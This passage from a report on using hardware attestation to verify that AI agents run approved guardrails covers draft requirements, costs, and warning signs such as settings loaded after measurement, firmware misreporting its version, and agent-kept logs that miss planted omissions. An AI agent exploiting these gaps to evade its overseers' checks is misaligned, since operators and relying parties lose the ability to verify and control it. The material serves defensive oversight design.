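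| Accepted evidence | A report from the pod's own confidential virtual machine, containing the pod's new public key. A protected node with an approved list will do if it runs only this customer's pods |
| Maximum age | Two minutes when the company releases a key. Each key opens one hour's drawings for one pod |
| Verifier | The company, or a service it hires, but never the supplier |
| Records | The company records each key it releases or refuses. The supplier records each drawing opened and each outside connection. They compare records weekly |
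| Response to failure | That pod gets no key. If more than five pods fail within an hour, the company stops all releases until the supplier explains why |
| Not to ask for | Other customers' data, the wording of prompts, or source code for parts that neither handle drawings nor enforce limits |

Once a machine has a decryption key, the company can't take it back as it could a payment credential. A single key for the whole archive would therefore expose every drawing if someone altered a pod after its check. With hourly keys, the company makes 50 × 24 = 1,200 automatic checks a day. If the pods share 2,400 drawings a day evenly, each key opens two drawings.

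The supplier's own record of outside connections is the weakest item, because a compromised recorder could leave some out. Zhao recommends routing consequential actions through a gateway outside the agent's control and having the gateway write a second record. Here, the supplier could send all outside traffic through a gateway run by another company, which would record only destinations, times and amounts of data.

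### A model owner and a hospital's server

The third draft is for a developer that licenses a diagnostic model to a hospital, which runs it on a server beside its MRI scanner.

| Item | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|
| Layers | Processor and GPU firmware, operating system, the program that serves the model, its export settings, and the weights |
| Accepted evidence | A report from a TEE covering processor and GPU, plus an outside inspector's statement that the room is locked and the seals on the case are intact |
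| Maximum age | A new report at start-up and before each key release, with permission to run for four hours. A new inspection every year and whenever someone opens the case |
| Verifier | A custodian that both sides accept and either can ask to replace |
| Records | The software version used for each scan, key releases and failed checks. Patient data stays in the hospital |
| Response to failure | Staff finish or safely stop the current procedure, then use an approved reduced mode. The custodian releases no new key until the hospital explains the failure |
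| Not to ask for | Patients' scans, administrator access to the hospital's network, or the power to stop the model during a procedure |

The draft includes the inspection because the hospital can open the case, and cheap physical attacks can forge a report. But a seal only reveals a break-in afterwards, so a developer whose weights are worth more than it could recover in court should keep them on its own servers, if the hospital can lawfully send the images there.

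The draft covers the weights mainly because the hospital and its regulator need to know that the server runs the cleared version.

### The cost for small operators

Hardware is rarely the main cost. AWS adds 10% to the hourly price of a virtual machine with AMD SEV-SNP when customers share the physical server, and nothing when one customer rents the whole server. For a $0.50-an-hour machine that runs all year, the surcharge is $438. The protection also slows processing, which costs more on busy machines. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) gives overheads of about 4–5% for Intel's older SGX, 5–10% for TDX and 4–8% for NVIDIA's H100 GPU.

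Expert time costs far more. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) describes a review of one attested system that took 12 weeks of effort. At an illustrative $15,000 a week, a review of that size would cost $180,000, as much as the AWS surcharge on about 400 such machines. Inexperienced operators may also lose performance through mistakes, since Asad and Grunseid attribute slowdowns of 30–40% to avoidable settings.

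The best reply is to exempt operators based on the loss they could cause, as in the break-even test, and to let the others share reviews. The OCC tells examiners to consider a bank's size, but a small bank whose agent can move $50 million still needs controls suited to that amount. It could use an already reviewed base system and pay only for a review of its guardrail. The software supplier can spread its costs over all its customers. In the third draft, the developer should pay because the proof mostly protects the developer's property.

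### Dependence on a few suppliers

The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six TEE platforms from just four companies: Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA. A strict requirement could strengthen those companies and the large cloud providers that rent out their chips. A flaw in one company's product could also stop many agents at once.

The drafts reduce the problem by not naming a maker. Open-source checking software also helps, because a relying party can use it instead of a chip maker's own service. Sokolov notes that one such verifier, Veraison, began at Arm, which gave it to an industry group. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, a system that lets Intel and AMD machines verify each other without shared trust infrastructure. These measures make it easier to change suppliers, but somebody still has to trust each chip's maker. The supplier with fifty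 pods can fairly easily divide them between two makers' chips, but a hospital with one server cannot, so its contract should state what happens if the maker stops supporting the chip.

Many of the people promoting attestation also sell it, which is a reason to be careful about their standards. OPAQUE sells it, as does the company that employs Asad and Grunseid. Trzupek's presentation on hospital devices gives the role of verifier to DigiCert, which employs Trzupek and sells verification services. Their technical arguments may still be right, but a requirement should describe the evidence needed and let any competent supplier provide it.

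### Trade secrets

An operator may worry that a detailed proof will reveal its prompts, suppliers or business methods. Hashes prevent much of this disclosure, as they would for the funder's secret scoring rubric. The design in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* keeps everything but the guardrail private. If the guardrail is secret too, an auditor can read it under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its hash.

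This objection is weakest for the first draft, because bank supervisors already handle confidential information. The bank can show source code to an examiner on its premises and keep the only copy. The objection is more serious for the software supplier, because a list of every tool and version could help a competitor or an attacker. The supplier could give the full list to the hired verifier and send the customer only the result and the guardrail's hash. In the hospital example, both sides have secrets, but the custodian can work from the server's measurements, so neither side has to trust it with weights or scans.

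### Open and older hardware

Many operators can't yet produce the evidence in these drafts. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. Old medical devices may lack even a security chip. Computers built from open designs can be easier for outsiders to inspect than those with commercial chips, but a verifier may reject them because no large maker has certified their keys.

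A relying party should accept other evidence if it would reveal the same kinds of tampering soon enough to prevent the harm.

| Substitute | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hosting | A company that neither side controls runs the guardrail and gives the operator no administrator access | Tampering by the host's staff |
| Supervised build | An auditor builds the software from reviewed source, installs it and keeps the administrator password | A later break-in |
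| Unannounced inspection | An inspector starts the machine from a separate drive and compares its files with approved hashes | Changes in memory, and changes that someone has already undone |

Unannounced inspection suits the bank supervisor, which can punish any violations it finds. Inspection can't replace the customer's check before each key release. Independent hosting could, because the supplier would no longer control the machine that opens the drawings. For an old scanner, a supervised build would help show that the hospital runs the cleared software. The build would not stop the hospital from copying the weights off the disk, so the developer should offer a less valuable model or run the model elsewhere. For open hardware, an independent laboratory could examine the design and certify the keys of the machines it has tested.

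### One assessment for many customers

If 200 customers each reviewed the software supplier's guardrail, they would do almost the same work 200 times. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation, which will write open specifications for assessing AI systems in the hope of avoiding such duplication. Its founding members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Arm, Mastercard and the insurer Armilla AI.

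Appia's plan relies on "evidence pass-through". Once a company has shown that its component meets the criteria, it passes the evidence to the companies that build on that component, so they don't repeat the assessment. OpenAI expects this to help when different organisations develop the model, the infrastructure and the application (*Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*). Nemko Digital (2026), another founding member, explains that each party remains responsible for the parts it controls.

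Sharing evidence could work well for anything that changes slowly. If 200 customers split the cost of one $180,000 review of the supplier's guardrail and build system, each would pay $900. They could also share reference values and a laboratory's opinion of the hardware. A pod's report goes out of date too quickly to share in the same way, so the engineering company could accept the shared review but should still check each pod before releasing a key.

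A supplier might also exaggerate what shared evidence shows, for example by presenting a model developer's certificate, which covers only the model, as approval of the whole agent. Nemko expects the specifications to give the parties a common way to name exactly which part an assessment covers, which should make this harder. Nemko also calls conformity "a technical result, not a legal status", so the bank supervisor could use an Appia assessment as evidence without treating it as proof that the bank has obeyed the law.

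It is too early to rely on the scheme. The detailed specifications were due in August 2026 under Nemko's timetable, and neither launch announcement mentions hardware attestation or how long evidence should remain valid. According to Appia's FAQ, the foundation has left open whether it will run assessment schemes itself. The members also write the criteria that may later apply to their own products, and Nemko earns money from assessments. Appia plans an advisory board drawn from universities, governments and civil society, but a relying party should still read the criteria before accepting a certificate based on them.

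### Signs of compliance on paper

A system can pass every attestation check and still have serious faults. Meta built WhatsApp's Private Processing so that AI could summarise encrypted messages inside TEEs without Meta being able to read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that a pre-launch review found 28 issues, eight of them severe.

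In one case, the machine loaded a settings file after taking its measurement, so an insider could have added a setting that loaded malicious code and the attestation would still have passed. The measurement also left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system, so a hostile host could have used them to describe a fake device with access to protected memory. The checking software trusted the firmware version in the attestation report instead of comparing it with AMD's signed certificate, and the report contained no fresh value from the user's device. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

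Trail of Bits thinks other systems are likely to repeat these mistakes, and recommends testing what happens when a component misbehaves. A relying party can ask for a simple version of this test, in which the operator changes one line of the guardrail on a spare machine and the verifier has to reject that machine. Logs need a similar test. Zhao cites an experiment that planted 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected them all.

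| Warning sign | What may be wrong | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The promise names no version, period or record | Nobody can prove it false | A rewritten claim with a rule for deciding |
| The agent changes weekly but its measurements never do | The evidence covers only the base system | A list of measured layers and the evidence from the last update |
| No check has ever failed | The verifier accepts everything, or nobody reads the results | A test with a deliberately altered guardrail |
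| Settings load after the measurement | Approved software can start with hostile settings | Measurement of the settings, or strict limits on what they may contain |
| The firmware version comes only from the report | Compromised firmware can lie about its version | A comparison with the chip maker's certificate |
| The operator chooses the nonce | The evidence may be old | A nonce from the relying party, or one that includes a public random number |
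| The operator alone approves reference values | An altered guardrail can become the approved one | An outside signature on the guardrail's value |
| Outsiders cannot rebuild the approved software | The reviewed source may not match the running program | A reproducible or supervised build |
| The log passes its checks but lists fewer payments than the bank received | The recorder left some out | A comparison with the bank's own records |
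| A failed check only sends an e-mail | The agent keeps working after tampering | Evidence that a failure blocks the key or the payment |
| The certificate covers a component but the contract describes the whole agent | Nobody has assessed the rest | A list of the parts that the assessor examined |
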